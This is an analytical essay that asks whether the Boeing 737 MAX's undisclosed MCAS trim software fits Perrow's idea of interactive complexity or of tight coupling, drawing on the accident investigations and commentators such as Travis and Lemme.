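# Hidden automation in Perrow's terms: interactive complexity or tight coupling

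## Perrow's two properties and what MCAS did

Normal accident theory explains why certain technologies keep having serious accidents however carefully people run them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He traced these accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack to recover when something goes wrong. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that training and good management could not have ruled out, which is why Perrow called such accidents normal.

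MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail surface, and Boeing had not told airline pilots that it existed. A false sensor reading set it off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

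Like aircraft software, an AI agent (an AI model that acts through software tools such as email or a command line) can have powers unknown to its users. How one classifies the MCAS case in Perrow's terms therefore affects where one looks for trouble in other systems. Someone who attributes it to unexpected interaction will want operators to have better information, while someone who attributes it to missing slack will want a way to stop or undo the action.

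### Complex interactions

Perrow's book defines complex interactions as "those of unfamiliar sequences, or unplanned and unexpected sequences" that are also "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible" (quoted in a HuffPost review of the book). Linear interactions follow the expected order of production or maintenance, or are easy to see even if unplanned.

In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A failure in the middle of the line will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a fault in one place can cause an odd temperature in a seemingly unrelated part of the plant.

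The definition has two parts, one about the sequence of events and the other about what operators can make of it, and an interaction can meet one without meeting the other. Another passage in the book, quoted in *when accidents are normal*, refers only to structure, describing a component that interacts with others "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". An interaction can therefore be complex even if an engineer designed it deliberately. This leaves open whether an interaction counts as unexpected when the engineer knows of the connection and the operator does not. Much of the argument about MCAS depends on that question.

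Perrow gives eight traits by which to recognise a complex system, each with a linear counterpart.

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts sit apart |
| Common-mode connections | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
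| Multiple controls that interact | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

A common-mode connection is one part that serves several functions, so its failure disturbs all of them at once. An example is a power supply that feeds both a machine and its alarm. Controls interact when adjusting one setting also changes the effect of another. Information is indirect when the operator reads a stand-in for what matters, such as the position of a switch instead of the position of a valve. Limited understanding refers to the process itself. An Ohio University *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* gives chemical reactions and turbulent flow as typical cases, since engineers know by trial that such processes work without always knowing fully why.

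### Tight coupling

Perrow uses "coupling" in its mechanical sense. He calls two things tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that whatever happens to one directly affects the other. His list of traits for tight coupling is shorter than the one for interactive complexity.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
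| The order of steps is fixed | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack in resources |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
| Substitutes are few, and designers chose them in advance | Substitutes also turn up by luck |

A tightly coupled system, as described in the last two rows, may have plenty of safeguards, but it leaves no room for improvisation because only safeguards planned in advance will work. A university can replace a teacher it loses, and a dean can retract a bad decision, but people can't improvise a similar remedy when a dam starts to fail.

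An unexpected interaction between failures is not enough to cause a normal accident. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Normal Accidents* points out that two failures may interact this way and do no great harm if there is time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. Its example of the dangerous case is two failures that start a fire and silence the fire alarm.

Three Mile Island shows how the properties combine. On 28 March 1979 the pumps stopped feeding water to the plant's steam generators, which drew heat from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked the water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. The light, a clear example of indirect information, showed only whether a signal had gone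 to the valve, as Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). All four failures came within thirteen seconds, according to the Ohio *Book Review*. The operators' instruments suggested that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do, and made matters worse. They also had little time, because the plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. Over half the core melted. Perrow holds that operators would have handled any one of the four failures easily.

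Engineers had added the misleading light as a safety improvement after an earlier failure of the same valve, which shows that an aid to operators can become one of the interacting parts. The quick-boiling generators also had a commercial purpose. Their design let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive hours out of service. Perrow thinks this is typical, and that companies accept complexity and tight coupling because they bring efficiency and are expensive to remove.

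Perrow did not always distinguish the two properties. The 1981 article describes the vulnerable systems as ones whose parts are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though the two terms meant the same thing. The book separated them.

### The grid, and two kinds of accident

Perrow places whole industries on a grid, with interactions on the horizontal axis, from linear to complex, and coupling on the vertical axis, from loose to tight. Neither axis has a numerical scale, so the positions are a matter of judgment.

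| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, government agencies with several goals |

Perrow's concern is with systems in the upper right cell, which are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A dam can fail terribly, and its tight coupling lets the failure spread, but people can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and values them, but nothing there has to happen within minutes. A system's position on the grid can also change. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart. As evidence for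 the scheme, Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker (1999) that devised measures of the two properties for chemical plants and found support for the theory.

Classification matters partly because the cells call for different management. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast along fixed paths and only people at the top see the whole. In a complex system, it is better to leave decisions to the operators, because only they are close enough to make sense of small failures that combine in unexpected ways. A plant with both properties needs both arrangements at once, and Perrow saw no clear way to provide them short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

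The grid leads to a distinction between two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path that somebody had foreseen. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody had foreseen. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* reduces the difference to whether the system's designers anticipated the interaction. Perrow counts design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment as parts, so a manual with a missing page is a faulty part, just as a cracked pipe is.

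Perrow says a system accident can start from a single source, provided that source leads to further events that are unanticipated and often unimaginable. This matters here because the aircraft's trouble began with one bad sensor.

The second strand in Perrow's account concerns blame. In the purest system accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. Perrow therefore denies that several of the best-known disasters of the 1980s were truly system accidents, including the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, since in all of them people made large and avoidable mistakes. On this view, system accidents are rare, and component failure accidents are far more common even in dangerous industries, partly because of pressure to produce. The two strands usually agree, but they can conflict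 when designers made a serious mistake and its effects also took everyone by surprise. One then has to decide which strand defines the term.

Perrow writes that if the two properties inevitably produce an accident, then we are "justified in calling it a normal accident, or a system accident". The aviation-safety page *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* raises a mainly logical objection to the whole scheme. It argues that properties are standing conditions, whereas an accident is an event, and a condition does not produce an event unless something sets it off. The correction is fair, and it helps to ask separately what sort of feature MCAS was on ordinary flights and what sort of accident followed when a sensor went wrong.

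### What MCAS did

Boeing added MCAS because of the engines on the 737 MAX. The MAX is a derivative of an older 737, with larger engines in a redesigned housing. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety investigators on the Lion Air crash, describes how Boeing's early tests and analysis suggested that these engines would spoil the handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wing loses its lift. For commercial reasons, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could move to it without simulator training. The company made some aerodynamic changes and wrote MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, existing software that made small adjustments to the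 tail.

MCAS controlled the stabilizer, one of two means of pointing a 737's nose up or down. The other is the elevators, hinged flaps on the tail that the pilot moves with the control column. The stabilizer is the whole horizontal tail surface, which also pivots, and its position sets the attitude the aircraft tends to keep when nobody is pushing or pulling the column. Setting it is called trimming, and pilots do it with a thumb switch on the control wheel, which runs an electric motor, or by turning a large wheel beside the seat by hand. If the stabilizer is in the wrong place, a pilot can hold the nose level with the column, but the further out of place it is, the harder the pilot has to pull, and beyond some point the elevators cannot compensate.

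The stabilizer travels through about 17 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in units of one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and the limit is zero.

MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a vane on each side of the forward fuselage measured it. Only one of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one after each power-up. One vane that read falsely high was therefore enough to activate MCAS, and it also disrupted other cockpit systems that used the same reading.

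Once active, MCAS drove the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds, which is faster than the older speed-trim software moved it. The original design limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests had shown that the aircraft needed more help at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the original, and 0.65 degrees at high speed. A full activation at low speed now lasted a little over nine seconds.

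The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its central position. KNKT calculates that two uncorrected activations at the new limit were enough to reach the stop. At the old limit, it would have taken seven.

The word "uncorrected" needs qualifying, because MCAS could activate again after a pilot intervened. In a real high-angle manoeuvre, the function would push the nose down and then return the stabilizer to its earlier position once the angle of attack dropped. A pilot could interrupt or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switch. Doing so reset the function, and if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS commanded nose-down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots who used the switch would keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance. If they did, each new activation started with the aircraft in balance, and the error did not build up.

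Suppose the pilot trimmed less than that, with the stabilizer starting at 5 units and a false reading calling for the full 2.5 degrees each time. MCAS moves the stabilizer to 2.5, and the pilot trims back one unit, to 3.5. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS moves it to 1.0. The pilot restores one unit, to 2.0, and the third activation runs into the stop at zero. The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is the one KNKT describes. A false reading by itself produced one activation and, perversely, the pilot's own use of the trim switch made the next one possible.

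KNKT lists three ways pilots could counter MCAS. They could stop using the electric trim, so that MCAS never reset. They could hold the trim switch long enough to bring the aircraft fully back into trim each time. Or they could use the two cutout switches on the console to disconnect the electric trim motor, and trim by hand from then on. On earlier 737s, pulling hard enough on the column also stopped nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that feature whenever MCAS was active because MCAS could not have worked otherwise.

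### What pilots did not know

None of this was in the pilots' manuals or training. Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began discussions in March 2016, the month Boeing decided to enlarge the function. In those discussions, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and leaving it out of the table of differences that determines what pilots must learn when they change models. The FAA agreed, though KNKT found no formal record of the reasoning in the meeting minutes. The FAA's final report on MAX training, in July 2017, did not list MCAS among the differences.

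Boeing's reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were not absurd. The function was automatic, took no input from the crew, and was not something pilots would encounter in normal flying. Boeing held that if it malfunctioned, pilots could follow the runaway stabilizer checklist they already knew, since the steps were the same whatever the cause. A federal rule also requires manufacturers to leave out of the manual anything that has no direct bearing on airworthiness or that the crew does not control. Perrow's work offers some support for Boeing's position, since he doubted that the operators at Three Mile Island would have been helped by a steady stream of technical bulletins to remember for years and recall in an instant.

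The weak point was the assumption that crews would recognize the failure as a runaway stabilizer. According to KNKT, the discussions about the manual did not consider a failure like the one on the Lion Air flight. A typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer, stopped, gave way when the pilot used the trim switch, and started again after a pause, so a crew might well mistake it for ordinary speed trim. Boeing's transition course for the MAX also did not review the runaway checklist. KNKT concluded that knowledge of MCAS would have improved the crew's chances, though this is the investigators' judgment and cannot be tested.

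Earlier 737s displayed a message when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. On the MAX, because of a software error, the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had done. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and postponed the fix to a software update scheduled for 2020. Pilots who had learned on the older model had no reason to suspect that the vanes could now disagree without the message appearing.

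Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on MCAS's larger authority and updated one description of the system. It did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, which still gave the old limit of 0.6 degrees, and KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known of the change.

### Hidden automated authority

MCAS had hidden automated authority. This is a general term for a system's power to act that its designers or vendor know about, but that nobody has disclosed to the people who operate the system or rely on it.

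Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A programming error that moves the stabilizer would be dangerous, but if the designers do not know about it, it is a defect they cannot disclose. The Speed Trim System, like MCAS, moves the stabilizer without a pilot's command, but pilots knew about it, so its authority was automated but not hidden. The missing disagreement message was hidden from pilots, at least at first, but a message cannot act. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Boeing discussed the omission with its regulator for a long time, but this left pilots no better informed.

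Authority can also be partly hidden. Someone who knew that MCAS existed but believed its limit was 0.6 degrees was wrong about the extent of its authority by a factor of four. Authority is always hidden from particular people, so what an FAA test pilot knew about MCAS was no help to a crew over the Java Sea.

Classifying MCAS in Perrow's terms is difficult because his properties belong to whole systems, and an aircraft already has both on his grid, even without it. The narrower question is whether MCAS's hidden authority made the aircraft's interactions more complex, its coupling tighter, or neither, compared with the same aircraft and software fully described in the manual.

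Hidden automation could be classified in four ways. It may be a case of interactive complexity, because the crews met an action they had no reason to expect and no means of interpreting, which is very nearly Perrow's definition. It may be a case of tight coupling, because people died when MCAS kept moving the stabilizer and left too little time and too few ways to recover, whatever the crews knew. The two properties may also be inseparable, because a crew that does not understand what is happening uses up its slack finding out. Or hidden automation may fit neither category. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS did and what triggered it, a single vane failed, and the company had chosen not to tell the pilots about the function. On that reading, the crashes were component failure accidents, which Perrow deliberately excluded from his theory, with a serious failure of disclosure behind them.

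## The case for interactive complexity

A function that pilots do not know about seems necessarily to meet both parts of Perrow's definition of a complex interaction, since its effects are unexpected and their cause is not visible. No pilot could have been familiar with the link between the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack vane and its stabilizer. Pilots could see the trim wheels turn when the stabilizer moved, but not why they were turning.

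The crews' ignorance does not by itself show interactive complexity, since people safely operate machines every day without knowing most of what is inside them. The case is stronger when the other effects in the cockpit are included, because a false vane reading disturbed several other things before MCAS.

### One vane and several alarms

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) assisted the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) covers the two crashes and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault but landed safely.

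On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began rattling the control column to warn that the wing was close to stalling. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also lower than the first officer's, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the air-pressure measurements from which they calculate both. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right, and the crew also got a general caution alert. None of this involved MCAS, which could not act while the flaps were out. Once the flaps were up, MCAS drove the stabilizer nose-down for nine or ten seconds, and the pilots had to pull harder on the column to keep climbing.

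| What used the false reading | What the crew noticed | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | Stick shaker | The wing is about to stall |
| Airspeed and altitude calculations | Left and right instruments disagree | The speed or pressure instruments are faulty |
| MCAS | Trim wheels turn, column grows heavy | A trim fault, or ordinary speed trim |

The vane was therefore a common-mode connection, feeding both the software that moved the aircraft and the instruments a pilot would use to work out what was wrong. The stick shaker and low airspeed reading called for lowering the nose, but the trim was already forcing it down, which called for raising it.

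One bad vane caused everything in the table, but only someone who knew about MCAS could have connected the last row with the first two. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its artificial resistance. He mentioned neither the vane nor the stabilizer, even though he had landed the aircraft and had time to think.

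Perrow also lists interacting controls as a trait of complex systems, and MCAS gave ordinary controls effects that were hidden from pilots. The thumb switch that corrected the trim also reset MCAS. The flap lever, which changes the shape of the wing, also switched MCAS on and off. On Lion Air 610 the flaps were out again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they went back in, the recorder shows more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. A crew that did not know MCAS existed could not have known that leaving the flaps out would stop it.

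Pilots were unlikely to learn about vane failures from experience. In *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Peter B (2019) pointed out that these failures are rare on any one aircraft but quite common across a fleet. A pilot might never encounter one in a career. A manufacturer can therefore expect the failure to occur, and almost every crew will find it unfamiliar.

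### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

Before certification, Boeing assessed the effects of unintended MCAS activation, up to the limit of the system's authority. It tested pilots in an engineering simulator, moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the column grew heavier and the nose went down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded whatever the underlying cause. It therefore did not simulate a false vane reading, and the pilots got no stick shaker or disagreement alerts. The stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also omitted those effects.

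Boeing rated the hazard "major" on a scale of "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". After it enlarged MCAS in March 2016, it had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator and kept the rating. The rating determines how much protection a manufacturer must provide through design, procedures and training.

In Perrow's terms, the crews encountered an interaction, whereas Boeing had tested a component failure. The NTSB gives a similar explanation without using Perrow's vocabulary. In a highly integrated aircraft, a single failure can produce many alerts because each connected system registers it separately. The board cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow attention, so that the pilot responds late or takes actions in the wrong order. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for this. On all three flights,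 the pilots responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first two concern existing safety assessments that rely on pilots responding immediately and correctly. Boeing should revisit these for the MAX, and manufacturers should do so for every other US-certified airliner, considering all the alerts a failure might produce. Where pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. The FAA should also notify foreign regulators, develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it should set design standards for diagnostic tools that show a crew which action comes first when many alerts occur at once, and then require their installation.

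These are remedies for interactive complexity, and they are good evidence that a body with no stake in Perrow's theory diagnosed a very similar problem. They are weaker evidence about hidden authority. The board was working from preliminary accident reports, and the NTSB (2019) stressed in its announcement that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. None of the seven recommendations is specifically about telling pilots which automatic functions exist. The board also compares the MAX crews to that of Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. There, too, a string of failure messages did not help the pilots find the cause, although no undisclosed function was at issue. A common-mode failure can therefore baffle a crew without secrecy. On the MAX, secrecy had the narrower effect of removing the one connection that would have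 explained the most dangerous symptom.

### How the interaction escaped analysis

A second official review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), examined how the aircraft was certified. The FAA commissioned it from specialists on its own staff and at NASA and nine other aviation authorities, with Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, as chair. In the covering letter, Hart writes that as systems become more complex they "may interact in unforeseeable ways", so an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still not be safe.

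According to the panel, the Changed Product Rule lets a manufacturer that modifies an existing design examine only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The vanes on the MAX were unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell into neither group, even though they affected MCAS. The panel found that the process "does not require analysis of all interactions at the aircraft level", and its members recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

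Boeing's own analysis had a similar gap. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no integrated safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. The analyses were spread across several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of them from the previous 737 without evaluating them sufficiently. The assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading came from earlier programmes. Adding MCAS made those assumptions invalid in certain conditions, but Boeing did not fully assess crew workload to check them. No one identified MCAS as needing special attention to human factors, so there were no test cases to evaluate how well its design suited pilots.

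Hidden authority plays a more direct part in this account than in the NTSB's. Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. Because Boeing had removed the function from the draft manual, the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The panel believes that if the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have required a special paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. This is a judgment about what might have happened, but it comes from people who do such work. If it is right, withholding the function both puzzled the crews and hid the interaction from specialists who could have found it before the aircraft carried passengers.

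The panel and Perrow use the word "complex" differently. The panel calls a system complex when small causes can have very large effects, and merely complicated when cause and effect are in proportion. It suggests that the aircraft itself may be only complicated, but that the aircraft together with its crew is complex. The forensic engineer Brady (2025), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, similarly compares the circumstances of the 2018 crash to a pile of sand that one more grain can bring down. Perrow, however, counts dams as linear even though a small crack can destroy one. The panel's distinction is more useful to his theory because it counts the crew as part of the system, which makes what the crew can understand one of the system's properties.

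### Travis, Ladkin and "normal failure"

The best-known attempt to apply Perrow's idea to the MAX is *The Case of the 737 MAX* by Gregory Travis (2019), a software developer and private pilot. He uses "normal failure" to mean that failures become more normal as systems become more complex. He thinks this problem is worst in systems meant to improve safety, where each addition helps less than the last, until additions do harm. Boeing added MCAS to improve safety, but Travis thinks it has probably killed more people than it could ever have saved, so he wanted Boeing to remove it. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was also added to improve safety.

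Travis compares the MAX with his own small Cessna, in which he had just installed an autopilot that can also move the trim. The regulator required him to carry pages of new documentation in the aircraft explaining what the autopilot could do, how to recognise a trim runaway and how to shut the system off. The Cessna is therefore an example of automation with the same kind of authority over the trim, but disclosed to the pilot. The comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the Cessna's autopilot also checks its sensors against one another and is weak enough for a pilot to overpower by hand.

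The essay reached a wide audience after the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a version of it. The security specialist Schneier (2019), in *Excellent Analysis of the Boeing 737 Max Software Problems*, called it the best analysis of the software causes that he had read. In *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX*, Peter Ladkin (2019), a professor at Bielefeld University who works on system safety, found technical mistakes in the essay, mostly about aerodynamics, and doubted Travis's account of the programmers' role.

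The 737 MAX is aerodynamically stable throughout its flight envelope, with or without MCAS, as Ladkin (2020) explains in *FAA chief '100% confident' of 737 MAX safety as flights to resume*. Travis was wrong to write that Boeing built a "dynamically unstable airframe" and used software to mask the fact. The only difficulty was that the controls grew lighter near the stall, which the certification rules forbade. Boeing's chief pilot, Craig Bomben, likewise says in AVweb's *A Pilot’s Inside View Of Boeing’s MAX Response* that the aircraft will not pitch up on its own but becomes less resistant to pitching up near the stall. In a reply on a pilots' forum, Travis accepted that the aircraft was statically stable and said that by "dynamic" he had mostly meant something that makes a problem worse.

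The essay also blamed the programmers for relying on one sensor, calling them "terribly far out of their league." Travis soon retreated from this in the comments below Schneier's post, where he wrote that the single sensor now looked like a deliberate decision, driven by the requirement that pilots need no new training. A few weeks earlier, *B737M MCAS* (Ladkin, 2019) had endorsed another engineer's view that the failure lay in the engineering of the overall system, not in any one component or discipline.

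These corrections do little to weaken the case for interactive complexity, and one of them strengthens it. If MCAS was meant to adjust how heavy the column felt, then Boeing changed control feel by moving the stabilizer, a surface powerful enough to put the aircraft into a dive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review regarded this as a new use of the stabilizer that the regulations did not address. A pilot who felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn had no reason to suspect a system for adjusting control feel.

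Travis uses Perrow's theory more loosely than his prose suggests. "Normal failure" in his sense needs only growing complexity, whereas Perrow requires particular kinds of interaction together with tight coupling. Travis also calls the *Challenger* disaster a textbook case, which Perrow expressly denied. His most useful remark, also in the comments on Schneier's post, answered a reader who had suggested that a cockpit message about disagreeing vanes might have helped. Travis said that pilots who had never heard of MCAS were very unlikely to work out from that message that the aircraft had full nose-down trim, and that the message would probably have added to their confusion. More information about the vane would have helped little unless the pilots knew what the vane controlled.

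### Unexpected to whom?

The main objection is that Boeing knew all this. It had connected the vane to MCAS itself, and by 2015 it had documented that a sensor failure could activate the function. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing had also analysed angle-of-attack failures at the level of the whole aircraft, using a single worst case in which one vane stopped working while the other gave a false reading. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. It had also considered repeated false activations, and judged them no worse than a single one because it assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft back each time. On this view, the designers had largely foreseen how the accidents could happen, and only the pilots were surprised.

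Perrow's definition favours judging complexity by what the operator understands. "Not immediately comprehensible" makes sense only in relation to someone who has to comprehend the events as they happen, and that person is the operator. In his original example, Three Mile Island, the engineers who wired the valve light knew what it registered. Perrow did not think their knowledge made the accident any less of a system accident, because they were not the ones at the panel. His advice to leave decisions in complex systems to the operators would also be odd if complexity were measured by what designers know.

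However, if an operator's ignorance were enough, any badly explained machine would be interactively complex and a good manual would make it linear. A new worker's ignorance of an assembly line doesn't make the line more complex. Most of the traits on Perrow's list describe how a system is built, regardless of what people know about it. The sensible version of the operator's reading therefore requires both ignorance and structure. A hidden function with its own sensor and one obvious effect might startle a crew, but they would have only one symptom to deal with. MCAS shared its sensor with the stall warning and the flight instruments, so the crews had to find an unknown cause among several misleading symptoms. Boeing's simulator sessions came close to testing the simpler case, and the company concluded that pilots could manage it. The comparison is imperfect, since pilots who test a particular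 malfunction generally know what is coming.

If "unexpected" instead has to mean unexpected to the designers, hidden automated authority cannot count as interactive complexity in itself, because by definition the designers know about the authority they have hidden. Only effects that they failed to foresee would count. MCAS partly meets this stricter test. The panel found that testing and certification had not identified the accident scenarios. It also found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after Revision C, which contained only the high-speed settings. Boeing added the low-speed settings in Revision D, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E.

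On that reading, though, the complexity comes from gaps in Boeing's analysis and would have been just as great if every pilot had read a full description of MCAS. The reading also weakens the link with Perrow's theory, which concerns accidents that good management could not have ruled out. In his letter, Hart describes interactions that nobody could foresee, but the panel's findings describe one that Boeing might well have caught with existing methods, such as assessing the function as a whole and comparing the signals from both vanes.

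## The case for tight coupling

737 crews had dealt with false stall warnings long before the MAX. According to KNKT, Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 list 27 flights on which the stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off. The crews turned back on 18 of these flights, diverted to a nearby airport on three and continued to their destination on five, and the outcome of one is unknown. Airlines received their first MAX aircraft only in 2017, so most of these crews had to deal with a doubtful warning but not with MCAS.

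These flights suggest that pilots can usually cope with a misleading alarm if the aircraft stays controllable while they work out what is wrong. The case for tight coupling is that MCAS was deadly because it removed the slack that confused people need to recover. Tilcsik makes a similar point about an expanding retailer in *The paradox of progress*, an interview about applying Perrow's theory to business. The retailer may be unable to simplify the expansion, but it can open a few shops at a time, leaving time to respond to surprises.

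The older aircraft had no MCAS, however, so a comparison with them cannot show whether its power or its secrecy made the difference. The case for tight coupling depends on identifying the slack that MCAS removed.

### The column cutout

The best candidate is the column cutout switch, which on earlier 737s stopped powered movement of the stabilizer whenever the pilot moved the control column the opposite way. If a fault drove the stabilizer nose-down, the pilot would see the nose drop and pull back, and this would interrupt the motor without the pilot having to diagnose anything first.

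Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, writes in a 2019 post on his blog, Satcom Guru, that Boeing had used column cutout switches like this one since the 707, both to stop a runaway stabilizer and to limit how far out of place it could get. If the switch trips when the column is halfway back, the stabilizer stops, whatever set it moving, and the pilot still has the other half of the column's travel to raise the nose.

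MCAS was meant to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling it up towards a stall, but this switch would have blocked that movement. Boeing therefore added a signal from the flight control computer that bypassed the switch while MCAS was active. A second signal let the trim motor run at its higher speed, which it otherwise used only with the flaps extended. By Lemme's figures, MCAS moved the stabilizer three times as fast as the autopilot did with the flaps up.

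KNKT reports from the flight recorder that the captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, well within the time Boeing allowed for a reaction. The stabilizer, moving at 0.27 degrees a second, had moved about half a degree by then. On an earlier 737, a firm enough pull would have stopped it there. On the MAX, because of the bypass, it kept moving for ten seconds in all, until the captain used the thumb switch.

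### Should the bypass have forced a fail-safe design?

Lemme thinks that bypassing the cutout should have changed the whole design. Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation "major" in normal flight. The next rating up, "hazardous", permits one malfunction in ten million flight hours. Boeing's analysis put false vane readings at one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times too often for that rating, so it would have ruled out reliance on one vane. MCAS would have needed a fail-safe design, in which no single fault can have a dangerous result.

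Most of the equipment for such a design was already on board. Each flight control computer contained a second processor that could have checked the first. Boeing's 757 and 747-400 had speed-trim systems with two processors and two sources of data, even though their column cutouts still worked. The 737's own Speed Trim System had run on a single channel since 1984 without serious trouble, and Lemme credits the column cutout with keeping its faults harmless. MCAS also ran on a single channel, but without the column cutout's protection.

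Boeing had considered a runaway that the column cutout switch could not stop. A passage of KNKT's report that Lemme reproduces describes a fault tree for it, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. The tree fed into an event that Boeing classed as catastrophic. It gave a probability below one in a billion that faulty inputs would cause an undetected false MCAS signal. On Lemme's reading, that figure covered errors inside the computer and assumed that any valid-looking vane reading was true. The engineers responsible for air data, meanwhile, left other systems to deal with false readings.

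He also objects to a calculation that Boeing used for flight outside the normal range of speeds and angles. There, Boeing did rate a false activation "hazardous". But it assumed that an aircraft would be in that condition only one time in a thousand, and so relaxed the permitted malfunction rate by the same factor:

(1 in 10,000,000) ÷ (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10,000 flight hours

This is ten times more lenient than the limit for the less serious "major" hazard. Lemme accepts the method for a function that fails to operate when needed, since harm then requires two independent events, but he rejects it for a function that operates when it should not. A reader of his post points out that a false activation can itself push the aircraft out of normal flight, so the two events are not independent.

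The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports some of this, but it never mentions the column cutout. Only Lemme claims that bypassing the switch should have forced a fail-safe design. The panel reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. It found that MCAS did not compare sensors and had no limit on its authority that matched the hazard rating, and that Boeing had missed an opportunity to use established fail-safe techniques. Boeing had also relied on pilots as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard by design, contrary to its own process instructions. The panel said the one-in-a-thousand figure used in the calculation was meant for choosing flight tests, not for proving that a system was safe enough.

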